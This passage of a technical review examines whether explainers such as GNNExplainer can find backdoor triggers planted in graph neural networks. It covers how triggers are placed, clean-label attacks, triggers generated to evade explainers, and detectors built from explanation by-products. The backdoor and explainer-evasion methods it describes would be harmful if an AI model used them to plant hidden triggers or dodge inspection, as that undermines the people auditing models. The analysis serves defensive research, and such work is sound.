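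The entropy penalty might explain the result on DBLP. Downer and colleagues gave it a weight of 1, so an edge that makes little difference to the prediction could end up with a mask value near either 0 or 1. The size penalty can't explain the result, because it is so weak that it barely pushes the explainer to drop a trigger edge.

Guan and colleagues tested their detector with three explainers, but they measured only how well it told backdoored graphs from clean ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored graph as more suspicious than a random clean one. For random triggers on MUTAG, it was 0.94 with SubgraphX and 0.93 with both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. All three explainers evidently captured enough for detection. But a detector can succeed with only part of a trigger, so these scores don't show that the three explanations overlapped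 with the trigger equally well.

The training loss might also matter. Ordinary training pushes the loss $\ell$ on each graph towards zero, but Guan and colleagues trained their model to minimise

$$(\ell - \gamma)^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label in the training data. The aim is to keep the loss on clean graphs near 0.5 while the loss on backdoored graphs, which are easier to learn, falls well below it. A model trained this way only partly learns the ordinary patterns, so they compete less with the trigger than in a model that a victim trains normally. When the researchers used an ordinary loss instead, the AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. This suggests that the modified loss isn't essential for detection, but they didn't compare the explanatory subgraphs with and without it.

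Trigger strength is harder to assess because neither team gives the ASR of the models behind its pictures, and the DBLP model may not have learned its trigger well. Across the attacks that Downer and colleagues tested with 20% of the training graphs poisoned, the average ASR ranged from 55% to 82%, so many of their triggers worked only part of the time. Some of the random triggers had a density of 1%. A trigger of twelve nodes has 66 possible edges, so at that density it has fewer than one edge on average and consists mostly of missing edges.

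Pictures of one graph per dataset are enough to show that GNNExplainer can miss trigger edges, but too few to estimate how often it does. A handful of good matches wouldn't prove that an explainer is reliable either. Even ten perfect matches on randomly chosen graphs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and researchers rarely choose their illustrations at random. Neither team ran a proper comparison, which would test every explainer on the same backdoored models and report the share of trigger edges found over hundreds of graphs.

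### Triggers placed where a model already looks

Two studies instead used an explainer to decide where to put the trigger. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) explained the predictions of a clean model. They then trained separate backdoored models with triggers on the parts of the input that mattered most to the clean model, on the parts that mattered least, or in random positions.

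For graph classification, they ranked the nodes with GNNExplainer, used the ranking to choose some of them, and replaced the links among those with a dense random subgraph. The trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, and 5% of the training graphs contained it. For node classification, they used GraphLIME, an explainer that ranks a node's features, and set a tenth of the features to 1. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets. GIN, GraphSAGE and GAT are common types of GNN.

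| Data and model | Random position | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GIN | 98.2 (2.8) | 93.7 (1.7) | 97.7 (2.7) |
| Facebook activity, GIN | 100 (3.9) | 95.4 (3.3) | 100 (0.5) |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7 (1.0) | 73.6 (0.6) | 82.2 (0.7) |
| Facebook activity, GraphSAGE | 64.2 (2.3) | 67.2 (2.6) | 69.6 (2.9) |
| Cora (citations), GAT | 86.0 (2.2) | 84.1 (0.7) | 84.2 (2.0) |
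| CiteSeer (citations), GAT | 96.4 (1.7) | 95.3 (1.4) | 96.3 (1.7) |

A trigger placed in parts of the graph that the clean model had ignored worked about as well as one placed in the parts it relied on, or better. The backdoored models apparently learned the trigger as a new pattern rather than as a change to the evidence they already used. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger on the most important nodes blurs the difference between the classes, so the model has to use more of its capacity to tell them apart and has less left for the trigger. They did not test this explanation.

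The type of model made a much larger difference than the position. On the Facebook graphs, the ASR was at least 95% with GIN and at most 70% with GraphSAGE. An explainer tested on both models could therefore seem better at finding triggers in GIN only because GIN had learned them better.

The importance scores describe the clean model, so these results don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that triggers in unimportant places are harder to detect. Once a pattern reliably changes the backdoored model's predictions, it has become important to that model, and an explainer applied after the attack might well find it.

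Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) tested this in a follow-up, *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, by again comparing the most and least important positions, this time only for node classification with feature triggers. They used GNNExplainer to rank the features, changed 5% of them and poisoned 10% of the training nodes. On Cora, where each of the 1,433 features records whether a certain word occurs in a paper, the trigger covered about 72 words.

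They tested two types of GNN on each of two datasets. With the trigger on the least important features, the ASR was between 98.7% and 99.9%. With the trigger on the most important features, it was 90.1% for a graph convolutional network (GCN), another common type of GNN, on Cora, and between 97.7% and 98.5% in the other three cases. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers then applied GNNExplainer to the backdoored models. If $T$ is the set of $n$ features where the attacker placed the trigger, and $P$ is the set of $n$ features that GNNExplainer now ranks highest, the recall score is

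$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

A random ranking would score about 5%. Most of the test nodes with a trigger scored above 50%, even when the trigger was on features that the clean model had ranked last, so GNNExplainer's rankings reflected the change in the model. Scores were generally much higher for nodes that the attack caused to be misclassified than for nodes on which it failed, which means the explainer tended to miss triggers that had not worked.

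The GCN on Cora was an exception. With the trigger on the most important features, recall was high even for nodes where the attack failed. Xu and colleagues suspected that GNNExplainer highlighted these features because they supported the node's original label, and that the attacker had chosen the same positions. To check, they doubled the length of both lists, so that $T$ also included the clean model's next most important features. If the backdoored model used only the trigger, about half of the longer list should match. Recall did fall by about half for the successful attacks, but it stayed high for the failed ones, where the model gave every node its original label. An explanation can therefore overlap almost completely with the trigger even when the trigger did not cause the prediction.

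### Clean-label triggers on Cora

In node classification with added trigger nodes, the main measurements come from the 2026 clean-label study by Zhang and colleagues. They introduced the important rate of triggers (IRT), the share of the $k$ most important nodes behind a prediction that belong to the trigger. Averaged over the set $V_P$ of poisoned nodes, it can be written as

$$\text{IRT}_k = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v \in V_P} \frac{|\text{Top}_k(v) \cap g_v|}{k}$$

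where $\text{Top}_k(v)$ is the set of the $k$ most important nodes for the prediction on node $v$, and $g_v$ is the trigger attached to $v$.

They measured the IRT on Cora for the same four earlier attacks they ran on Pubmed, again restricted to clean labels. ERBA attaches small random subgraphs, while GTA, DPGBA and UGBA generate a different trigger for each node. The table shows the results alongside each attack's ASR against a GCN on Cora.

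| Attack | IRT, top 3 nodes | IRT, top 5 nodes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 12.3% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| GTA | 21.0% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| DPGBA | 33.8% | 34.7% | 59.6% |
| UGBA | 42.4% | 44.3% | 68.3% |

For every attack, most of the top three nodes were clean. The attacks have the same order in all three columns, so those whose trigger nodes rank as important more often also work more often. Clean accuracy was about 80% in all four cases, compared with 84% for a model without a backdoor.

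Zhang and colleagues infer that the weak attacks fail because the model does not use the trigger, since a poisoned node's ordinary neighbours are already enough to predict its label. In their plots of GNNExplainer's results for ERBA and GTA, the clean neighbours ranked above the trigger nodes in importance. Their own attack, designed to make the trigger more important, also had a higher attack success rate.

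This account is plausible, but the IRT is hard to use as evidence for it because the researchers define it over the poisoned training nodes and measure the ASR on test nodes. When a training node belongs to the target class, its clean neighbours are good evidence for the target label, so an explainer that picks them out may be entirely correct. The clean neighbours of a test node from another class point to a different label, which makes the trigger a much more likely cause of a change to the target label. An explainer could therefore be correct in ranking the trigger low on the training nodes and high on the test nodes, but the table can't show whether this happened.

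The IRT also needs a chance level for comparison. With a three-node trigger like ERBA's, a random ranking would give an IRT of 43% if only four clean nodes were within the model's reach, and 10% if 27 were. The number of clean nodes within reach varies across Cora, so an IRT of 42.4% could be well above chance for one node and no better than chance for another. A three-node trigger can also fill at most three of the top five places, which caps the five-node IRT at 60%.

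A model can learn to use the trigger even when the labels are clean. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Xu and Picek, 2022) introduced the attack that Zhang and colleagues adapted as ERBA. In its original setting, graph classification, the attack reached an ASR of 85–88% on MUTAG and about 98% on NCI1, compared with 18% for ERBA on Cora. Xu and Picek suggest that the model adds the trigger to the subgraphs it treats as signs of the target class. If so, an explainer should be able to find the trigger, but they did not run one to check.

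The two versions differ in their triggers as well as their tasks. Xu and Picek's trigger rewired the links among a set of nodes a fifth the size of the average graph, while the Cora version attached only three nodes to a victim node. Downer and colleagues got an average ASR of only 55–57% for clean-label attacks on graph classification across a wide range of trigger sizes and densities. The size and density of the trigger probably matter as well as the labels.

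### A bound that says nothing about Cora

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to connect importance with success. For a node $v$ with true label $y$ and a trigger attached, they state that

$$P(f(v) = y_t) \le 2d \exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_y \rVert^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the IRT (not the loss threshold above), $d$ is the number of features and $\deg(v)$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. The vectors $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_y$ are the average features of the target class and the true class, and $S$ is the largest possible size of a feature value. A smaller IRT makes the right-hand side smaller, so the theorem appears to show that an attack with an unimportant trigger must usually fail.

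But a probability is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 1. Cora has 1,433 features, each either 0 or 1, and its nodes have about four neighbours on average. The factor in front of the exponential is therefore 2,866, and $S$ is 1. The class averages lie between 0 and 1 for every feature, so the squared distance between them can't exceed 1,433. Reaching that maximum would require every word to appear in all the papers of one class and none of the papers of the other. Even then, with an IRT of zero, the bound for a node with four neighbours is

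$$2866 \times e^{-2} \approx 388$$

Any realistic pair of classes is much closer together, which makes the bound even larger. In the extreme case, a node would need at least 16 neighbours for the bound to fall below 1. If the squared distance were 10, the node would need about 2,280 neighbours in a network of 2,708 nodes. Rescaling the features doesn't help, because $S$ shrinks along with the distance.

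The proof also has problems. Partway through, $\gamma$ becomes the trigger's share of a node's neighbours, which is unrelated to what an explainer ranks as important. The last step drops the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the final expression doesn't depend on $\gamma$.

The case for a link between importance and success therefore rests on the measurements. Besides the results on Cora, Zhang and colleagues used GNNExplainer to compare their attack with UGBA and DPGBA on four networks, and the attacks with more important triggers consistently had a higher ASR. When they varied how often edges join nodes with the same label in synthetic versions of the four networks, the IRT and ASR of their own attack also stayed closely aligned. These results are good evidence of a correlation, but they don't show whether importance itself makes an attack succeed, since a trigger that the model has learned well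 should score highly on both.

### Did the explainer fail, or did the model ignore the trigger?

When an explanation leaves out a known trigger, a researcher can test it by removing the trigger and running the model again. If the label changes, as it does in the toy model, an explanation that includes no part of the trigger is wrong. If the label stays the same, the model didn't need the trigger for that prediction, and the explanation may be correct without it.

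Removing the trigger doesn't by itself show whether the model has learned it. In a clean-label training example, the ordinary content and the trigger may each be enough to produce the target label, so removing either one would leave the label unchanged. The researcher would also have to add the trigger to an example from another class and see whether the label changes. With both results for each input, the researcher could count the explainer's real mistakes.

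The 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to this, because it separates successful attacks from failed ones. Except for the GCN on Cora, its results suggest that many of GNNExplainer's apparent misses occurred because the trigger didn't work. That is also the easiest explanation for ERBA's results on Cora, where the trigger was rarely among the most important nodes and the attack succeeded on only 18% of the test nodes. Some of those nodes might have received the target label anyway.

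The result for UGBA is less clear. Its trigger worked on 68% of the test nodes, so the model had learned to use it. Yet trigger nodes filled fewer than half of GNNExplainer's top three places for the poisoned training nodes. GNNExplainer may have missed triggers that mattered, or the model may have relied on the trigger only when the ordinary evidence favored a different class. Computing the IRT for the successfully attacked test nodes would help distinguish these possibilities.

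The DBLP result is equally ambiguous without a test that deletes the trigger edges missing from the explanation. GNNExplainer kept all the trigger nodes, so the model may have responded to those nodes without depending on most of the edges between them.

However, explainers can probably miss a trigger that a model uses. Downer and colleagues also trained a generator to produce triggers to which GNNExplainer would assign little weight. With a fifth of the training graphs poisoned, these triggers had an average ASR of 61%, compared with 66% for random triggers. With a tenth poisoned, the averages were 67% and 63%. If the generator worked as intended, the models were relying on edges that GNNExplainer marked as unimportant. But the researchers used these triggers to test their detector and did not count how often GNNExplainer left them out.

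## Why are graph triggers hard to explain?

An explainer can miss part of a trigger for several reasons, only some of which are specific to graphs. Any neural network can respond to half of a pattern, react oddly to an input with a piece removed, or learn something other than what its trainer intended. In GNNs, message passing also makes some shapes hard to tell apart and spreads a trigger's effect to clean nodes, and people can rarely check a graph by looking at it.

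### Spare edges

The toy model from the first section doesn't need its whole trigger. Suppose the ring's own ten edges stay in place and only the trigger's six edges vary. The total then depends mainly on how many of the six are present:

| Trigger edges present | Ways to choose them | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 198 | Harmless |
| 5 | 6 | 176 | Harmless |
| 4 | 15 | 154 or 156 | Harmless |
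| 3 | 20 | 136 or 138 | Harmful |
| 0 to 2 | 22 | 90 to 120 | Harmful |

Any four of the trigger's six edges are enough to activate the backdoor, and there are 15 ways to choose four. An explainer's output for such a redundant trigger depends on how it searches.

Deleting one edge at a time doesn't reveal the trigger. Removing any one of its six edges leaves the label unchanged, so all six score zero. Deleting two at a time doesn't help either. A counterfactual explainer needs three deletions to change the label, and these show at most half of the trigger.

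An explainer that searches for a small sufficient set of edges, as GNNExplainer does, stops at four of the trigger's six, because a fifth would increase the size penalty without changing the label. The choice of which two to omit is arbitrary. A soft mask could instead keep all six edges at 64% strength, which preserves the label at a slightly lower size penalty (6 × 0.64 = 3.84, rather than 4). But the entropy penalty, which makes explanations easier to read, is about 0.65 per edge at that strength and zero for edges that are fully on or off. It therefore counts against the mask that shows the whole trigger.

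Shapley values do pick out all six edges. If the edges are added in random order, the label changes at the fourth one. Each edge is equally likely to be the fourth, so each gets a score of 1/6. However, the scores would be the same if the model needed all six edges or any one of them, so they don't show how many edges the model needs.

Fidelity can't distinguish a partial explanation from a complete one here. With the ring left in place, removing the four reported edges changes the label and keeping only those four preserves it, so the four-edge explanation gets the same perfect scores as the full trigger.

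Scoring nodes instead of edges avoids some of this, because every trigger node is necessary even though no single trigger edge is. Removing one node's three trigger edges leaves a triangle and a total of 138. This may be why GNNExplainer kept all the trigger nodes but few of the trigger edges in the DBLP example. It is also consistent with *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022), which tested eight explainers and found node explanations more reliable than edge or feature explanations.

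Agarwal and colleagues also found that explainers did worse when the planted pattern that determined the label was larger. Their unfaithfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's output shifts when only the explanation remains. It averaged 0.75 for a five-node "house" and was 60% lower for triangles. These were ordinary patterns rather than triggers, but a larger trigger also gives a model more edges that it can do without.

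Image triggers can also be redundant. An image classifier may recognise a trigger patch from half of its pixels, which would make the trigger hard to explain for the same reason.

### Interchangeable edges

Symmetry is a more graph-specific source of arbitrary choices. If two parts of a graph can be swapped without changing the graph, message passing treats them identically, and a gradient-based explainer must give them equal scores. But an explanation is usually a list of the top $k$ edges, and if the cut-off falls between two edges with the same score, the choice of which one to include is arbitrary.

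Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied 25 molecules from MUTAG that each have two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, gave the two groups exactly equal scores. Yet for six molecules, the ten-edge explanation included only one of the groups, and which one depended on the order in which the software stored the edges. When the researchers swapped in the other group, the model's output stayed the same.

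GNNExplainer can give different scores to symmetric parts of a graph, because its optimisation can produce an asymmetric mask. In one molecule, it gave one nitro group 2.93 times the score of its symmetric counterpart.

The trigger's edges in the ten-node ring form three symmetrical pairs: 1–3 with 6–8, 3–6 with 1–8, and 1–6 with 3–8. An explanation limited to the five most important edges has to split a pair, while one limited to four or six doesn't have to. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting interchangeable edges together, which added an average of only 0.43 edges to explanations of MUTAG molecules.

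Some symmetry is common in molecules, occurring in 93.4% of the 4,337 graphs in the Mutagenicity dataset. It split an important group in six cases out of only 25, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 43%. A trigger attached to one side of the graph can also destroy a symmetry, so the explainer has no tie to break.

### Shapes that message passing cannot tell apart

A six-node cycle and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. If every node starts with the feature 1, the toy model gives each node a value of 3 after the first layer and 9 after the second, so the total for each graph is 54.

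More layers or different weights would not help. All the nodes in these two graphs start out the same and have the same number of neighbours, so message passing keeps them the same after every layer. Keyulu Xu's team and Christopher Morris's team showed in 2019 that any standard message-passing GNN can distinguish only the nodes that colour refinement distinguishes. Colour refinement repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours.

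If an attacker plants the six-node cycle as a separate piece in some training graphs, the backdoored model will respond to two triangles in exactly the same way. It can only have learned something like "six more nodes with two neighbours each", not "cycle of six". An explainer that highlights the cycle has found the right edges, but a person would probably infer the wrong rule from them. A model-level explanation that showed two triangles would be just as correct, even though it would look like a failure.

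GNNs do learn rules of this kind. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a GNN built from decision trees, whose learned rules people can read. On a benchmark for finding nodes in planted cycles, *DT+GNN* reports that the model looked for nodes whose neighbours have exactly two neighbours. The benchmark is therefore wrong to treat the edges of the cycle as the correct explanation. A backdoored model may similarly have learned a count or a density, which would fit the earlier finding that random triggers worked about as well as a fixed one on the Twitter data.

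Node features can distinguish the six-node cycle from the two triangles. If one node has a different feature, two layers of message passing carry it to five nodes of the cycle, but in the triangles it reaches at most three nodes, however many layers there are. Most real graphs have features that vary in this way.

Attachment to a host graph can break the tie too, given enough layers. Suppose a single edge joins one node of the cycle, or one node of a triangle, to the ring. A two-layer GNN that simply adds up its neighbours' values still can't separate the two cases. By the third layer it can, because a node next to the attachment point has different surroundings in a triangle than in the cycle. (A GCN scales each message by the nodes' numbers of neighbours and can do it in two layers.)

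But a model may not use every distinction it could draw. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs that took the types of chemical bonds as input, then tested whether the models separated pairs of atoms that differ only in their bonds. The model for MUTAG separated 99.7% of the pairs, but the one for Mutagenicity separated only 13.9%. An explanation of the Mutagenicity model that distinguished such atoms would usually be making a distinction that the model doesn't make.

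### Clean nodes that carry the trigger's effect

In a one-layer version of the toy model, the trigger changes only the values of the trigger nodes. In the two-layer version, clean nodes account for 22% of the rise in the total. With a third layer of the same kind, the total rises by 684, and clean nodes account for 30% of that rise.

A trigger's effect can spread far in larger graphs. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) used random graphs with 300 nodes and about three edges per node. Most nodes were within four edges of one another, so a four-layer GNN could carry a trigger's influence to most of the graph.

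This matters most for explainers such as PGExplainer that take the final node representations as input, because a trigger also changes the representations of nearby nodes that the attacker did not modify.

The trigger also makes nearby host edges more important. Deleting edge 1–2 lowers the total by 10 in the plain ring but by 16 once the trigger is in place, because the edge now passes on messages from a node with many neighbours. An explainer that ranks this edge higher as a result is describing the model correctly, but a comparison with the inserted trigger would count the edge as a mistake.

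Influence spreads inside both image and graph models, but a graph trigger, unlike an image trigger, often changes which parts of the input are neighbours. For example, nodes 1 and 6 are five edges apart in the plain ring, and the trigger directly connects them.

Explainers that mask or delete input edges are less affected by this problem, because removing the six trigger edges removes their effect everywhere, including in the clean nodes. The spread of influence therefore blurs the ranking around a trigger more than it hides the trigger.

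### What cutting does to a graph

Most explainers test a subgraph by removing it, and the result depends on how they remove it. Deleting the trigger's six edges restores the plain ring, with a total of 90. Setting the four trigger nodes' features to zero gives a total of 78. Deleting those nodes leaves two single nodes and two pairs, with a total of 18.

The toy model predicts "harmful" in all three cases because its rule works on any graph. A trained model has learned only from the graphs in its training set. If none of them resembled a few disconnected nodes, such an input is off-distribution, and the model's output for it could be almost anything. A large fall in the predicted probability may then mean either that the subgraph mattered or that the cut produced an off-distribution graph.

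*On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained on connected graphs may do poorly on explanations that come in several pieces. The same problem can affect the search for an explanation. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a GNN normally trains on edges that are either present or absent. A soft mask feeds it partial edges, and the gradients that guide the explainer may be unreliable there. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) adds that the explainer and the person who evaluates it may remove edges in different ways.

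These effects can make a harmless part of a clean graph seem decisive, because removing it breaks the graph apart. They can also make a real trigger seem unimportant, because the model doesn't respond to it without a host graph.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a random sample of the other edges along with the explanation, so that the test graph looks more like the original.
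- *MixupExplainer* (2023) combines the explanatory subgraph with a randomly chosen base graph.
- GInX-Eval, a method from 2023, retrains the model on graphs with parts removed, so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar.

Retraining is poorly suited to backdoors because it produces a different model from the one under suspicion. If the removed parts include the triggers, the new model may not have a backdoor.

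Combining the explanation with another graph suits backdoors much better. The attacker has already trained the model to respond to the trigger inside many different host graphs, so a clean graph with the trigger added resembles the training data. The toy model's trigger isn't sufficient by itself, but adding it to another plain ring produces the label "harmless" again. If adding a reported subgraph to many clean graphs changes their predictions to the target label, the damage from cutting the subgraph out of its original graph can't be the reason. The test requires clean graphs from other classes, and it may fail for a trigger that an attacker tailored to a single host.

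Off-distribution inputs complicate explanations of any neural network, and researchers first developed remedies for images. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* argues that these remedies are difficult to transfer to graphs. One reason is that a missing edge has no neutral substitute comparable to the blurred or grey patch that can replace part of an image.

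### Explanations that nobody can check by eye

A person can see that a photograph of a dog is mislabelled "cat", and a strange patch in the corner suggests why. Jiang and Li point out that people usually can't tell a graph's true label from its structure and features. So even if an explainer highlights exactly the trigger's edges, its user might take them for a normal part of the graph.

Expert knowledge helps people spot triggers in some fields. If the nodes in the ring were carbon atoms, a chemist would notice at once that something was wrong, because each trigger node has five neighbours and a carbon atom forms at most four bonds. No comparable rule limits who can be friends with whom on a social network.

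An inspector could compare the explanations of many suspicious graphs and look for a recurring subgraph, rather than judge one explanation by eye. This works only if the attacker reuses the trigger. Some attacks, such as the one by Xi and colleagues, generate a new trigger for each graph. Downer and colleagues describe another attack, TRAP, whose changes differ from graph to graph and follow no fixed pattern.

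A feature-only trigger has no characteristic subgraph either. In the plain ring, raising the feature of any four nodes from 1 to 3 raises the toy model's total from 90 to 162 and changes the label to "harmless". The four nodes can differ from graph to graph, and no edges change.

Such triggers may have a statistic in common, in this case the sum of the features. Comparing the flagged graphs' feature values or edge counts might reveal it even when pictures of their subgraphs look unrelated.

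Attackers can vary image triggers too, but images share a grid, so an inspector can overlay the highlighted regions. Graph nodes have no standard order, and checking whether two explanations contain the same subgraph can take a lot of computation. *GnnXemplar* (2025) tested methods that summarise a GNN's behaviour on node classification through shared subgraphs. These methods performed poorly because subgraphs rarely repeat exactly in real networks, and one often ran out of memory on large or dense graphs.

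### The inserted trigger is an imperfect answer key

Experiments on backdoors usually treat the inserted trigger as the right answer and measure how much of it an explainer finds. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned against relying on such comparisons, because a GNN may predict a label without using the planted pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified. These include redundant evidence, and all of them have counterparts in backdoors.

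A model may have a default label. *DT+GNN* gives an example in which each graph contains either a house or a cycle. The model learned to recognise only houses and labelled everything else a cycle, so nothing in a cycle explains the label "cycle". An attack might exploit such a default by removing the links that are evidence for the true label. The model would then fall back on the target label, and no subgraph of the input could show why.

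If the attacker attaches the trigger directly to a victim node, a method that always reports the node's nearest neighbours will find at least part of the trigger without using the model. A high score for finding triggers therefore means little unless it beats this baseline.

Redundancy calls for several right answers. Agarwal and colleagues compare an explanation $M$ with every answer in a set $\zeta$ of valid ones and keep the best match:

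$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \frac{|M \cap M^g|}{|M \cup M^g|}$$

The fraction is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In the toy example, a four-edge explanation scores 0.67 against the whole trigger but 1 against the closest of the 15 sufficient sets. The whole trigger scores only 0.67 against those sets, so the list of valid answers should include it too. But writing the list requires knowing the model's rule, and nobody knows the rule for an ordinary trained GNN.

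An explanation can also match the expected answer and still be wrong. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made a dataset in which a small motif determined each graph's label. In one version, the rest of the graph also tended to differ with the label, which gave the model a shortcut much as a trigger does. PGExplainer still highlighted the motifs, and its explanations closely resembled those for a model trained without the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues conclude that PGExplainer failed to expose the bias. They are probably right, but the biased model may still have relied partly on the motif, and they had no independent record of which features the model used.

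A network trained on images or text may also learn a different pattern from the one its trainer intended. For backdoors, the tests described earlier can help determine what the model responds to, by removing the trigger or adding it to an example from another class.

### How stable is GNNExplainer?

An explanation that changes from one run to the next would be unreliable for finding a trigger. Results from 2026 on GNNExplainer seem to conflict, partly because some researchers reran it on the same model and others retrained the model first.

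Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran GNNExplainer repeatedly on the same model and input, for a range of node and edge tasks. They converted the distance between two runs' edge scores into a stability score, where 1 means the edge scores were identical. GNNExplainer's average stability was between 0.96 and 0.99.

But GNNExplainer's edge rankings were poor. Nerini and colleagues tested rankings by deleting edges, starting with the most important, and counting how often this lowered the model's output more than deleting edges in random order did. A random ranking should score about 0.5, and GNNExplainer scored between 0.48 and 0.60. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored between 0.83 and 1.00. GNNExplainer ranked features much better, scoring 0.90 in node classification.

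The ranking test counts ties as failures, so redundancy lowers the score. In the toy example, even a perfect ranking of the trigger's edges would tie with a random one after both the first and second deletions, so it could score at most a third. But Input×Gradient did far better on the same test and models, so ties alone can't account for GNNExplainer's results.

The stability score compares the sizes of the edge scores, not their order. If every edge scored close to 0.5, with random differences of about 0.02, two runs would have a stability of 0.97 even if their rankings had nothing in common. This could help explain why a 2024 benchmark by Kosan and colleagues found much less agreement. It compared the explanatory subgraphs from different runs of several explainers and found a Jaccard index of about 0.5, according to Xu and colleagues. Two ten-edge explanations with that index share six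 or seven edges. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues traced only 0.4% of the differences between GNNExplainer's runs to a swap of symmetrical parts, so interchangeable edges are not the main cause.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also varied the model, training three types of GNN to distinguish two kinds of random graph. In one, edges join nodes purely at random. In the other, each new node is more likely to link to existing nodes that already have many neighbours. Every model reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature importances changed with the type of model, the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed.

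The researchers expected a node's number of neighbours to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how neighbours are distributed. GNNExplainer often ranked other features as high or higher, including the core number, which is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a part of the graph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours in that part. The researchers take this as evidence against the explainer, but GNNExplainer may have been right, because a model could classify these graphs perfectly from the core number alone. When each new node arrives with three links, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3, while in a purely random graph of the same size the core number varies.

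Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that a new seed may lead the model to learn a different solution, or GNNExplainer to explain the same solution differently. Results from Nerini and colleagues suggest that the model's solution changes, at least for features, because GNNExplainer's stability for features was 0.96 or 0.97 when the model was fixed. Neither team used backdoored models, and Nerini and colleagues did not test graph classification. If backdoored models behave the same way, two models trained on the same poisoned graphs could learn different parts of a trigger, and explanations that disagree about it could both be correct.

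## Can the by-products of explanation tell backdoored graphs from clean ones?

A detector can work with an incomplete explanation, even one that leaves out half of the trigger. It only needs a number that usually differs between backdoored and clean graphs, and explainers produce several as by-products. Examples include the drop in predicted probability when the explanatory subgraph is removed and the shape of the explainer's loss curve during its search.

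Three teams have built detectors for graph classification on this idea, and all three report good results. These results depend heavily on the proportion of test graphs that contained a trigger. With some proportions, even a useless detector can get high accuracy or a high F1 score, the two measures these teams rely on most.

### The explainability score

The detector by Jiang and Li computes an explainability score (ES) for each graph, defined as fidelity+ minus fidelity−. In the earlier illustration, the score was 0.81 for the graph with the trigger and −0.05 for the clean one.

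The defender computes the ES for a small set of graphs known to be clean and takes the highest value as the cut-off. Any incoming graph that reaches the cut-off is suspicious. If new clean graphs resemble the $n$ in the set, each has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring higher than all of them, so 50 clean graphs would give a false-alarm rate of about 2%. However, a single clean graph with an unusually high ES can push the cut-off above the scores of many backdoored graphs.

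The defender then deletes the important edges from the suspicious graph and runs the model again. The number of edges to delete is a problem, because the defender doesn't know how big the trigger is. Jiang and Li noticed that importance scores vary more across a graph when the trigger is small. They therefore use the coefficient of variation,

$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the edge scores and $\mu$ is their mean. They keep $c_v$ between 0 and 1 and treat it as the share of edges to leave alone.

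Suppose an explainer scores each of the six trigger edges in the ten-node ring at 0.8 and each of the ten ring edges at 0.3. The mean is 0.49, the standard deviation is 0.24 and $c_v$ is about 0.5. The rule deletes the highest-scoring half of the 16 edges. This removes the whole trigger and two ring edges, and the toy model's label returns to "harmful".

The rule works less well when the scores barely vary. For example, a gradient-based explainer gives all ten edges of the plain ring the same score, so $c_v$ is zero and the rule counts every edge as important. If the detector flagged such a graph by mistake, the repair would remove all its edges.

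On MUTAG, with 5% of the training graphs poisoned and a trigger a fifth the size of the average graph, the defence cut the ASR from 77% to 5%. On AIDS, it lowered accuracy on clean graphs by about four percentage points. But Jiang and Li didn't compare the defence with deleting the same number of edges at random. In the toy example, deleting any eight of the 16 edges disables the backdoor, so the fall in ASR alone doesn't show that the explainer found the trigger.

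Most of the backdoored graphs that the detector missed were sparse. Jiang and Li suggest that in a graph with few edges, every edge matters to the prediction, so the trigger stands out less. The score also misses triggers that work only in combination with their host graph, such as the toy model's, because both fidelities equal 1 and the ES is therefore 0.

### XGBD: how well does the subgraph do alone?

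Guan and colleagues designed their detector, XGBD, to screen a training set without needing any graphs known to be clean. It builds on the observation that image classifiers tend to learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones. The effect is weaker for graphs. With 10% of the training graphs poisoned, they trained a model for one pass through the data and selected the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Only 29% of the selected graphs were backdoored on the AIDS dataset, and 38% on ENZYMES, a set of protein structures in six classes.

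XGBD widens the gap in four steps:

1. Train a helper model on the suspect data, using the special loss $(\ell - 0.5)^2$ described earlier.
2. For each training graph, use SubgraphX to find an explanatory subgraph of at most four nodes, or six on ENZYMES.
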